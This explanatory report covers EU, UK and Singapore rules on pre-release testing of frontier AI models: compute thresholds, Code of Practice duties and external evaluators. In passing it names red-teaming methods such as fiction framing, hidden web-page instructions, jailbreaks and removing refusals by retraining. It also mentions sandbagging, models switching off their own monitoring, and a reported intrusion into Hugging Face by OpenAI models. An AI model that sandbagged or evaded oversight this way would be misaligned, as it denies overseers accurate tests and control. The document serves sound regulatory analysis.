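# Pre-release testing of frontier AI models in the EU, the UK and Singapore

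## What pre-release testing is and where the law asks for it

Pre-release testing examines what a frontier AI model can do, what it tends to do and what people can make it do, before its developer releases it to the public. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. The European Union requires this testing by law, but the developer runs the tests and no official approves the release. The United Kingdom and Singapore have no equivalent law and rely mainly on agreements with developers and published guidance.

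"Frontier model" is an everyday term, and the models it covers change as better ones appear. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, uses fixed categories instead. It defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The language model underneath a chatbot is the usual example. Some general-purpose models are classed as models *with systemic risk*, meaning they are capable enough to do harm at scale to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure computing power. The testing duty applies only to models with systemic risk.

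According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the similar-sounding term *high-risk AI system* covers particular uses of AI, such as scoring exams or sorting job applications. These systems have separate rules.

A model's *provider* is the company that develops it and releases it under its own name. The legal equivalent of release is *placing on the market*, which happens when the provider first makes the model available in the EU. A model available only in the United States has not been placed on the EU market.

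### What the tests look for

A model evaluation is any structured test of a model. The main kinds are used to answer different questions. To compare them, suppose a developer fears that its new model could help people break into computer networks.

A *capability test* measures whether the model has the skill at all. Testers may use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with known answers, or build a simulated network and record how far the model gets into it. They may also run a human uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and another without it, and the researchers compare the results. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced models, keeps a series of hacking tests of graded difficulty. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that two OpenAI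 tools broke the hardest of these tests in five hours.

Capability tests can easily underestimate a model, because it may refuse the task or lack the right software tools or enough time. Testers therefore try to draw out its full ability, which is called *elicitation*, for instance by working with a version from which the developer has removed the refusals. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code for general-purpose models, must leave a safety margin in case elicitation falls short when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

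In *adversarial testing*, or red-teaming, testers act as attackers. They take the model roughly as users will get it and look for any way to make it misbehave. They might present a hacking request as fiction, split it into harmless-looking pieces, or hide instructions in a web page that the model will read. Because the search is open-ended, it can find failures that nobody had thought to look for. A red team that finds no failures shows much less than one that finds some, since another team with more time might have succeeded.

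A *safeguard test* is narrower. It assesses one protective measure, such as a filter meant to catch hacking requests. Testers may use any red-teaming technique to find out how often the filter stops an attack and how much skill and time an attacker needs to get past it.

The relative importance of capability and safeguard test results depends on the case for release. If capability tests show convincingly that a model cannot do a dangerous task, weak safeguards are a smaller problem. If the model can do it, the developer's case depends on the safeguards and the tests of them. That case is harder to make for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because users can remove many of the safeguards. The case for releasing those models therefore has to depend mostly on the capability results.

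### Four meanings of "mandatory testing"

People use the phrase "mandatory testing" for arrangements that put different parties in charge. A law can require the developer to test its own model, or to bring in an independent external evaluator, a tester with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. It can also give a government body the power to test a model when that body sees a need, or forbid release until a government has approved the model, as most countries do with new medicines.

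| Arrangement | EU | UK | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer must test | Yes, for models with systemic risk | No | No, though guidance encourages it |
| An outsider must test | Not as a general rule in the Act; the Code expects it in some cases | No | No |
| A government body may test | Yes, by legal power | With the developer's agreement | With the developer's agreement |
| A government must approve release | No | No | No |

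The EU's duty on developers is the firmest entry in the table. Article 55 of the AI Act (as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. The article doesn't mention safeguard tests by name, but a provider can hardly show that it has mitigated a risk without checking that the mitigation works.

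The Act is much less strict about the use of outside testers. Recital 114, in the European Commission's AI Act Explorer, refers to testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". That wording may allow a provider to do all of its testing in-house. The Code puts more emphasis on outside testers, but providers don't have to sign it.

Government testing in the EU rests on Article 92 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's text, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, may evaluate a model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It may do so only to judge compliance when the information it has requested from the provider is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientific experts. It may use outside experts and ask for access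 to the model, including the source code. These powers are discretionary, so a provider can release models that the AI Office has never tested.

The UK has an experienced government tester, UK AISI, but it "is not a regulator", as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put it in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), and voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models before release. The committee, a group of members of the House of Commons who examine the government's work in this area, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

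That gap may narrow, because in October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the clause, described very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to run tests. *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* (Telecompaper) described a more modest purpose, which was to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and an industry consultation to follow. On either account, the clause is part of a cyber security bill, which is much narrower than a general duty to test every frontier model before release. The committee still included model access in the list of gaps it published a month after the government tabled the clause.

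None of the governments in the table has to approve a model before its release. The EU comes closest, though headlines can overstate how close. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) listed evaluation before release and restriction of access among the Commission's new powers. An approval system keeps a product off the market until officials approve it, but under the AI Act the provider judges the risk against criteria it wrote itself and goes ahead, and the Commission has to act if it wants to stop or reverse the release.

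British debate has conflated some of these arrangements. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that on 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Drug companies face a much stricter requirement than giving outside researchers access, because they also need a regulator's permission to sell.

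### Binding rules, codes, promises and guidance

Testing rules also differ in what happens to a company that ignores them. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member state without further national legislation. The Commission can fine a provider that breaches the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in details that the Act leaves vague. Signatories write a *Framework*, a standing document on how they assess risk and decide whether to release a model. For each model, they also send the AI Office a *Model Report* on its risks, tests and safeguards. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's obligations apply whether or not a provider signs. Under Article 55, a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. A provider that follows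 neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta gave up one way of demonstrating compliance when it announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

Signing the Code seems to give a company an accepted way to demonstrate compliance, but no legal presumption that it complies. Article 55 uses the phrase "presumption of conformity" only for harmonised standards, and its wording for codes, about demonstrating compliance, is weaker. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless wrote in July 2025 that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take adherence as showing compliance. The practical advantages CSET described, less paperwork and more legal certainty, may well be real even without that presumption.

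Article 55 of the Act obliges providers to test their models but sets no date by which they must have done so. The timing appears in Recital 114, which calls for model evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and guide courts in reading its articles, but they do not create duties by themselves. The Code explicitly requires its signatories to complete a full risk assessment before the model reaches the market. A provider that has not signed the Code could try to argue that the Act lets it test later. That argument looks weak, because Article 55 also requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from placing the model on the market, and it is hard to see how a provider could do that only afterwards.

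Voluntary commitments are not backed by any such law. A company promises to do something, or agrees to let someone else do it, and can usually withdraw without legal penalty. The EU has also used voluntary commitments through its AI Pact, in which the Commission invited companies to meet key obligations of the Act while the law was being phased in. In the UK, government testers rely on voluntary cooperation for access to models. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with leading developers and the US government. In the same announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, urged developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but he had no general power to order this.

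Guidance is even less binding. A government publishes what it considers good practice, and a company that has made no commitments can ignore it. Guidance can still matter, because customers may write it into contracts and legislators may later copy it into law.

### How the rules arrived

The main dates fall within three years.

- **November 2023.** The UK hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Governments, among them the UK's and Singapore's, agreed with leading developers to work together on testing new models before and after release. The agreement was political and created no legal duty. The UK founded UK AISI in the same year.
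- **2024.** The EU adopted the AI Act in the spring, and it entered into force on 1 August, with different parts taking effect on different dates.
- **2 August 2025.** The duties on general-purpose models began to apply, including the testing duty for models with systemic risk. The Commission could not yet enforce them. It had published the Code three weeks earlier, and the year that followed gave providers time to work with the AI Office on meeting the rules.
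- **2 August 2026.** The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the most advanced models would have to address risks including cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the testing duty, and enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule.

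As of early December 2026, the UK still tests frontier models by agreement. Its business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said on 6 December that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because a British law could lead to the country losing access to the newest models. Singapore has no law requiring developers to test frontier models before release and instead uses voluntary frameworks and published testing guidance.

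## Which models the EU duty covers and when it begins

Article 55 requires a company to test a model only if it is a general-purpose AI model and has systemic risk. The first condition is easy to meet. Article 3(63) of the AI Act requires "significant generality" but gives no figure. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model below that threshold still counts if it proves broadly competent, while a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP doesn't, because it does one narrow job. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

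The second condition is much narrower. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". That bar rises whenever a better model appears. Carey (2025) argued in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds uncertainty into the law here instead of resolving it.

Under Article 51, a model can enter the category in two ways. It is presumed to qualify if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation, which include evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users, its scalability and the tools it can use, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models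 in the AI Act*. Under the annex, a model is also presumed to have a high market impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For every token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model to correct it, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

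| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 | Just above |

A company can also calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The European Commission's example uses Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed. On the same assumptions, the 400-billion-parameter model would take about 20 million chip-hours, or 16,000 chips running for 53 days. Providers may use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%, so a provider could in good faith place a model near the threshold on either side of it.

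The short formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so using the full parameter count makes the estimate too high.

For most other purposes, the formula underestimates the legal total, which is cumulative, because it covers only one training run. The Commission's general rule is to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and generating private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computing used to generate all 100 counts. The 70-billion-parameter model in the second row would cross the threshold if work after pre-training (the main run on a large body of data) added another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under 60% of the original run.

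The total excludes some computing that makes a model better. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The computing that trained the larger model doesn't count, so the small model can gain much of the larger one's ability and stay below the threshold. The total also excludes the computing a model uses when it answers, though a model may solve problems in an hour that it couldn't solve in a few seconds. The Act addresses models like these through designation, which depends on the Commission noticing them.

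### Notification and objections

Providers make the first classification themselves. Mätzler wrote in December 2026 that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Providers usually know before the model meets the threshold. Companies plan their computing well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training begins. The Commission may therefore receive the notice long before there is a model to test. The notice must give the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider whose estimate is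 below the threshold must keep counting the FLOP it uses, because later training can push the model over.

The provider can argue in its notice that the model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk. It must support this with evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts showing that the model will not be among the most advanced. The European Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model safe enough to leave the category, because providers of models in the category must have safeguards anyway. The provider's duties continue until it learns that the Commission has accepted its arguments. If the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again.

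If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway and may fine the provider. Providers of models designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months if they have new reasons.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have published one. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is a poor substitute, because signing is voluntary and open to companies without such models. Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute if its developer has published the parameter and token counts, but they can't confirm how the Commission has classified it.

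### The chairs' warning about scope

The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter thought the threshold would soon cover too many models. In a statement that appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of that part of the Code, they said they had assumed that only "about 5-15 providers" would have to follow the rules. Estimates suggested that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years, though the two numbers aren't directly comparable because one provider can have many models. The chairs worried that a fixed compute threshold would stop distinguishing the most advanced models from the rest, and that companies well behind the frontier would face duties written for the companies at it.

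They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than computing power, set up a fast way to contest the presumption, and state that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. The Commission's guidelines, approved eight days after the Code came out, met some of these requests. They explain how to contest the presumption and confirm that "most advanced" does not mean a fixed level of capability. When the Commission considers an objection, it will also look at how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which should help providers whose models are only just over the threshold.

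Under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change such details without reopening the whole law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would brief member states that September. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found that the Commission hadn't committed to changing the threshold, even though tens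 of models were likely to exceed it in the coming months. The Commission doesn't seem to have amended it since, so 10^25 FLOP remains the working figure.

Raising the computing threshold would exempt companies behind the frontier, but it would also exempt some capable models that needed relatively little computing. The Commission would then have to designate more of those models individually, and the same internal note listed developing the criteria for systemic risk as a low priority.

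### Modified, open-weight and older models

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 5 trillion further tokens. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. If the original model had systemic risk, the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the testing duty.

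The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach this level. It chose the figure because it expected a change of that size to alter a model's risks in ways the original provider could not have foreseen. But fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals can make the model much more dangerous with a tiny fraction of the original computing, and the person who does it will usually not become a provider under the one-third rule. The guidelines seem to leave it to the original provider to anticipate such changes in its own risk assessment.

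Providers of open-weight models, which anyone can modify, have the same testing duty as other providers if their models pose systemic risk. The Act exempts some openly licensed models from certain paperwork, such as technical documentation for the authorities, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The European Commission notes that providers of such models may need to assess and reduce the risks before publishing the weights, since many measures are harder to apply afterwards.

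Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and it applies the 2027 deadline throughout that model's life. A provider could therefore argue that an upgrade released in late 2026 has until August 2027 to comply if it comes from the same pre-training run as a model on the market before August 2025. Models from a new pre-training run don't get the extension.

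### When testing has to start

Article 55 sets no date for the tests. Recital 114 calls for them before release but does not bind providers by itself. But Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development, which suggests that assessment should begin well before release.

Other parts of the Act support the opposite reading. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The Commission nevertheless considers that some duties, including risk assessment, apply during development when a company intends to release the model. In its view, a model's life starts with the large pre-training run, and assessment must continue from then on, with more thorough work before key decisions.

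These provisions are probably best reconciled by starting from the word "provider". A company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. From that day it has to show that it has assessed the risks, including those from development and from the release itself, so a company that has done no testing by then is already in breach. A company that abandons a model before release is probably not in breach, even if it never tested the model. Notification is due earlier, as soon as the company knows that the model will cross the threshold.

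The Code gives signatories a more definite schedule. They run lighter evaluations at chosen points during development, in addition to the full assessment before release. They must also confirm their Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release.

### Models used only inside the company

These rules are least certain for a model that its developer never releases. If only release triggers the duty, it would not cover a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release.

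A model used only inside a company can still have effects outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, pointed out that OpenAI reported the broadest confirmed role for a research model used only internally. She warned companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act.

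The main support for her view is Recital 97, which deals with companies that build their own models into their own systems. The European Commission summarised the recital's exception for internal use as having three conditions: the model must serve purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, its use must not affect people's rights, and it must not have systemic risk. On that reading, a frontier model could never qualify. The Commission's later guidelines are less clear. They count internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects people's rights in the EU, and their example doesn't mention systemic risk. The law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* likewise gave only those two conditions and concluded that internal use is generally out of scope.

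There are good arguments for the narrower view, that the duty doesn't cover models a developer uses only internally. Recital 97 can't create a duty by itself, and "placing on the market" means supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market. A US developer whose staff use a model only in California can fairly say it has supplied nothing in the EU. The Act also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and developers might rely on that exclusion when they use one model to help build the next. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) works through the arguments on both sides and calls the matter "an open question".

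Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. On the Commission's approach, a period like that is now part of the released model's life, so the provider's risk assessment should cover it. The same may be true of an internal version that shares its pre-training run with a public model, because the Commission regards the two as one model. It is hardest to tell whether the duty covers a model that has its own pre-training run, never leaves the company and is used only to help researchers build other models.

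Signatories of the Code have accepted somewhat more than the Act requires. Their Framework must take account of the models they are "developing, making available on the market, and/or using", and the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. But the full assessment is tied to placing on the market, so a model used only within the company might receive only the lighter evaluations. Because the Code is a way of complying with the Act, it also can't extend the Act to models that the law leaves out. California has addressed the problem more directly with Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models.

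## What the EU requires a developer to test

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires model evaluation and adversarial testing. Article 55(1)(b) requires the assessment and mitigation of systemic risks and their sources. Neither names a particular risk, test or passing score.

Annex XI lists the technical documentation a provider must keep for the AI Office. This must include a detailed description of the provider's evaluation strategies and results, with the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying the model's limitations. Providers must also describe any adversarial testing they did, which can be internal or external.

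Most of the detail on testing is in the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute publishes in full online. The chapter binds only signatories, but the Commission will probably compare other providers' methods with it.

On paper, the chapter sets a high standard. Its glossary defines *best practice* as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available, and *state of the art* as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. Signatories must usually meet the state of the art, so a company can't defend a weak test by saying its competitors use it too. It may use a less advanced method only if that method conclusively rules out the risk. The standard also rises over time, so a test that was good enough in July 2025 may be inadequate for a model released today.

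The Commission doesn't seem to have revised the chapter since publishing it. The chairs had asked for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with AI Office guidance in between. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study from October, provides some guidance by interpreting the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The AI Office has also started work on standards for outside evaluators.

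### Identifying risks and writing scenarios

A signatory's full assessment starts with a list of risks, and four of them are compulsory for every model.

| Risk | What the developer must consider | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help that makes an attack or accident much easier to cause, or much more harmful | Questions from specialists about why a laboratory procedure failed |
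| Loss of control | People losing the ability to direct, change or shut down the model | A simulated job in which the model could switch off its own monitoring |
| Cyber offence | Help with large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | A simulated company network for the model to break into |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of what large groups or powerful decision-makers believe or do | An experiment on how far long conversations with the model change people's opinions |

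The tests in the last column are only illustrations, because the Code doesn't prescribe a particular test for any risk.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry position paper, had asked the drafters to remove the fourth risk, harmful manipulation, from the list. It argued that manipulation depends mostly on the product around the model, and that the Act already bans manipulative AI practices. Although the drafters kept the risk on the list, the objection identifies a real difficulty for testers. A developer can measure how persuasive its model is in an experiment, but the effect on an election would also depend on who used the model and how many voters they reached.

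Signatories must also look for other risks, starting from the five broad types of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health and concentration of power. A risk stays on the list only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale through the products that use the model. These criteria leave the developer a lot of discretion. It could argue, for instance, that discriminatory output is not a systemic risk because much weaker models also produce it.

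To help developers find the causes of a risk, the Code lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (things a model tends to do) and 13 other factors, such as the number of users and how the company releases the model. One of the capabilities, a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated, also affects how reliable the tests are.

For each risk, the developer then writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. The Code calls for an "appropriate" number and level of detail but otherwise leaves the scenarios to the company. The type of attacker the company chooses for a scenario later helps determine how intensively testers must probe the model.

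### From evaluation to risk estimate

Before designing its tests, the developer gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past incidents, forecasts and what competing models can do. It then evaluates the model, choosing from methods in the Code that include benchmarks, red-teaming, human uplift studies and *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait so that they can study it. Where a realistic test would involve classified material, such as weapon designs, the developer can use a substitute.

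The Code requires open-ended testing, so a developer that ran only a fixed set of benchmarks would fall short of it even if every score were reassuring.

Tests may show that a model is good at hacking, but the size of the risk also depends on how many people would misuse it, whether its safeguards would stop them and how well their targets defend themselves. Signatories must therefore do *risk modelling*, which means tracing the steps from the model to the harm in each scenario. They use this to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

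The estimate can be a number, a range or a label such as "moderate". That flexibility is reasonable, since nobody has good data on how often AI-assisted biological attacks occur. But it also means that one company could call a risk "moderate" and another call it "high" on the same evidence, without either clearly breaking the Code.

These steps can overlap. If testers discover that the model can do something unexpected, the developer may need a new scenario and more tests. It doesn't have to repeat earlier work that still fits the risk.

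### What counts as a good test

Appendix 3 of the chapter sets quality rules for the evaluations in a full assessment. The lighter checks that signatories run during development don't have to meet these rules.

A test needs *internal validity*, meaning that its result is accurate for the setting in which it was run. If a model saw the test questions during training, its score may reflect memory more than skill. Too few attempts can also produce a misleading score, as can a software bug that stops the model halfway through a task. The Code suggests remedies such as larger samples, repeated runs under varied conditions and a close reading of what the model did.

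A test has *external validity* if its result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A model that breaks into a simulated network with no security staff might fail against a real company whose staff notice the attack. The developer can show external validity by documenting how the test differs from the real world and by testing in a variety of settings.

*Reproducibility* means that other people can repeat the test and get consistent results. This can conflict with internal validity, since a published test may end up in the next model's training data. Giving the data, code and methods securely to the AI Office instead of publishing them is one way to avoid this.

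The rule on elicitation calls for state-of-the-art techniques that also reduce the chance of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs worse because it detects a test. The Code also sets two minimum conditions:

- The testers must be at least as good at getting results from the model as the people who might misuse it in the scenario.
- The test must match the way people will probably use the model, including the software tools they will connect to it.

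Under the first condition, a developer of an open-weight model has to consider attackers who retrain it. It also gives developers a reason to write scenarios about unskilled attackers, whose abilities are easier to match in testing. The separate requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation should limit how much developers gain by doing this.

Elicitation often means giving the model more time or more attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' practices with the Code, records flexible limits on how long a model can work in cyber tests, and results that count a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of five attempts. In July 2026, UK AISI published guidance for outside evaluators on behalf of an international network of government testers that includes the EU. The guidance advises them to improve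 their elicitation over several rounds, and covers how to choose benchmarks and make results comparable. Such shared guidance matters because the Act requires standardised methods and the field has few.

A developer must separately test the model's safeguards by attacking them, for example with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) or with further training that removes its refusals. The more the developer relies on a safeguard to justify the release, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard.

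The testers need suitable expertise and resources. The Code gives a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field as examples of adequate experience. The same industry position paper had objected that such qualifications favoured one kind of tester, and in the final text they are indicative. Testers must also get adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes the version with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning and the internal calculations behind its answers.

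The Code gives 20 business days as an example of an adequate minimum for most risks and methods. This includes time to design or adapt a test, fix it, run it and analyse the results. Because the figure is only an example, a company could justify a shorter period for a simple, familiar test, and a new type of experiment might need much longer.

Even with these rules, the developer makes many of the important choices, including when to stop testing. Signatories of the Code must record key decisions in their risk assessment, be able to justify their choice of methods, and show the AI Office both the record and the justification if it asks. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) therefore goes somewhat too far, as far as signatories are concerned, in arguing that nobody holds providers accountable for such choices or compels providers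 to disclose them as decisions. The criticism applies better to the public, which has no right to see those records.

### Independent external evaluators

The Code requires signatories to have both their own staff and independent external evaluators test the model. The external evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. The company must give them adequate access, time and resources, by the same standards as for its internal team. It may not store or analyse their inputs to the model or its answers without their express permission.

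There are two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must show three things:

- It foresees no materially different scenario for that risk.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
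- It has no other reason to think the new model is materially more dangerous.

The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment itself or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The company must also know the model well, which in practice likely means using one of its own. If a reference model later stops qualifying, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

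This exception suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. It should rarely cover a new flagship, which is usually meant to be more capable. One weakness is that a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, provided the company has no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

The other exception applies when a company looks for a qualified evaluator and can't appoint one. It must start looking early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it finds. If it still can't appoint one, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A public call followed by a typical test would take at least 40 business days, or eight weeks, not counting time for contracts. A company that started looking two weeks before release would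 have trouble claiming this exception.

Companies using either exception must justify it in the Model Report. The Code doesn't specify how many evaluators there should be or how much of the testing they should do, and evaluators can't veto the release.

It is also unclear how independent an evaluator can be when the developer pays for the work. The Code rules out financial dependence but sets no limit on fees. At a workshop in July 2026, the AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The experts suggested clarifications, including to the criteria for financial and management independence. The workshop report gives the AI Office's current views, which may change. In it the AI Office calls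 outside evaluators "a key element" of assessing systemic risk and cites Article 55(1)(b) as well as the Code. Article 55(1)(b) doesn't mention outside evaluators, but if a company that hasn't signed the Code uses none, the AI Office will probably ask why.

The AI Office is now considering a more intensive arrangement called *embedded evaluation*, in which outside evaluators work within a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from November 2026, invited experts to a January workshop on the subject. The open questions include whether evaluators should see models that the company uses only internally, and when the company could delay or redact their findings. Martino Lena noted that Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

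After release, signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, again unless it is similarly safe or safer. The Code protects these evaluators from legal retaliation if they follow certain rules, and normally bars a signatory from delaying publication by more than 30 business days. It gives no equivalent protection to evaluators who test a model before release.

### The dispute over outside testing

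The first draft of the Code raised the possibility that the EU itself would test models before release. The draft, dated 14 November 2024 in the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), called for enough independent expert testing before release, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators". The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* pointed out that the Act didn't provide for such tests and questioned whether the AI Office had the expertise to run them. The final Code doesn't name the AI Office as a pre-release tester.

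Another industry paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objected that developers would have to give outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access, along with time, computing power and engineering help. It said this went far beyond existing practice, in which developers give selected testers access under strict security and confidentiality rules. It preferred methods that work after release, such as bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. The Bundestag lobby register (2025), where companies disclose documents they send to the German government, dates the paper to February 2025 and the one on the third draft to April.

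The third draft, in March 2025, kept outside assessment. Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA, a technology lobby group, called it "burdensome", and that another group, DOT Europe, objected that the AI Act didn't require it. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* made the legal argument in more detail, citing Recital 114's mention of internal testing. It added that there were few qualified assessors and no settled way to judge their tests. It recommended that the Code encourage outside assessment rather than require it, and only when the model posed additional risks and the company lacked internal expertise but could find a qualified assessor.

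The final exceptions roughly match the first and last of those conditions. The Code has no exception for a company with enough expertise of its own. Such an exception would probably have excused most large developers.

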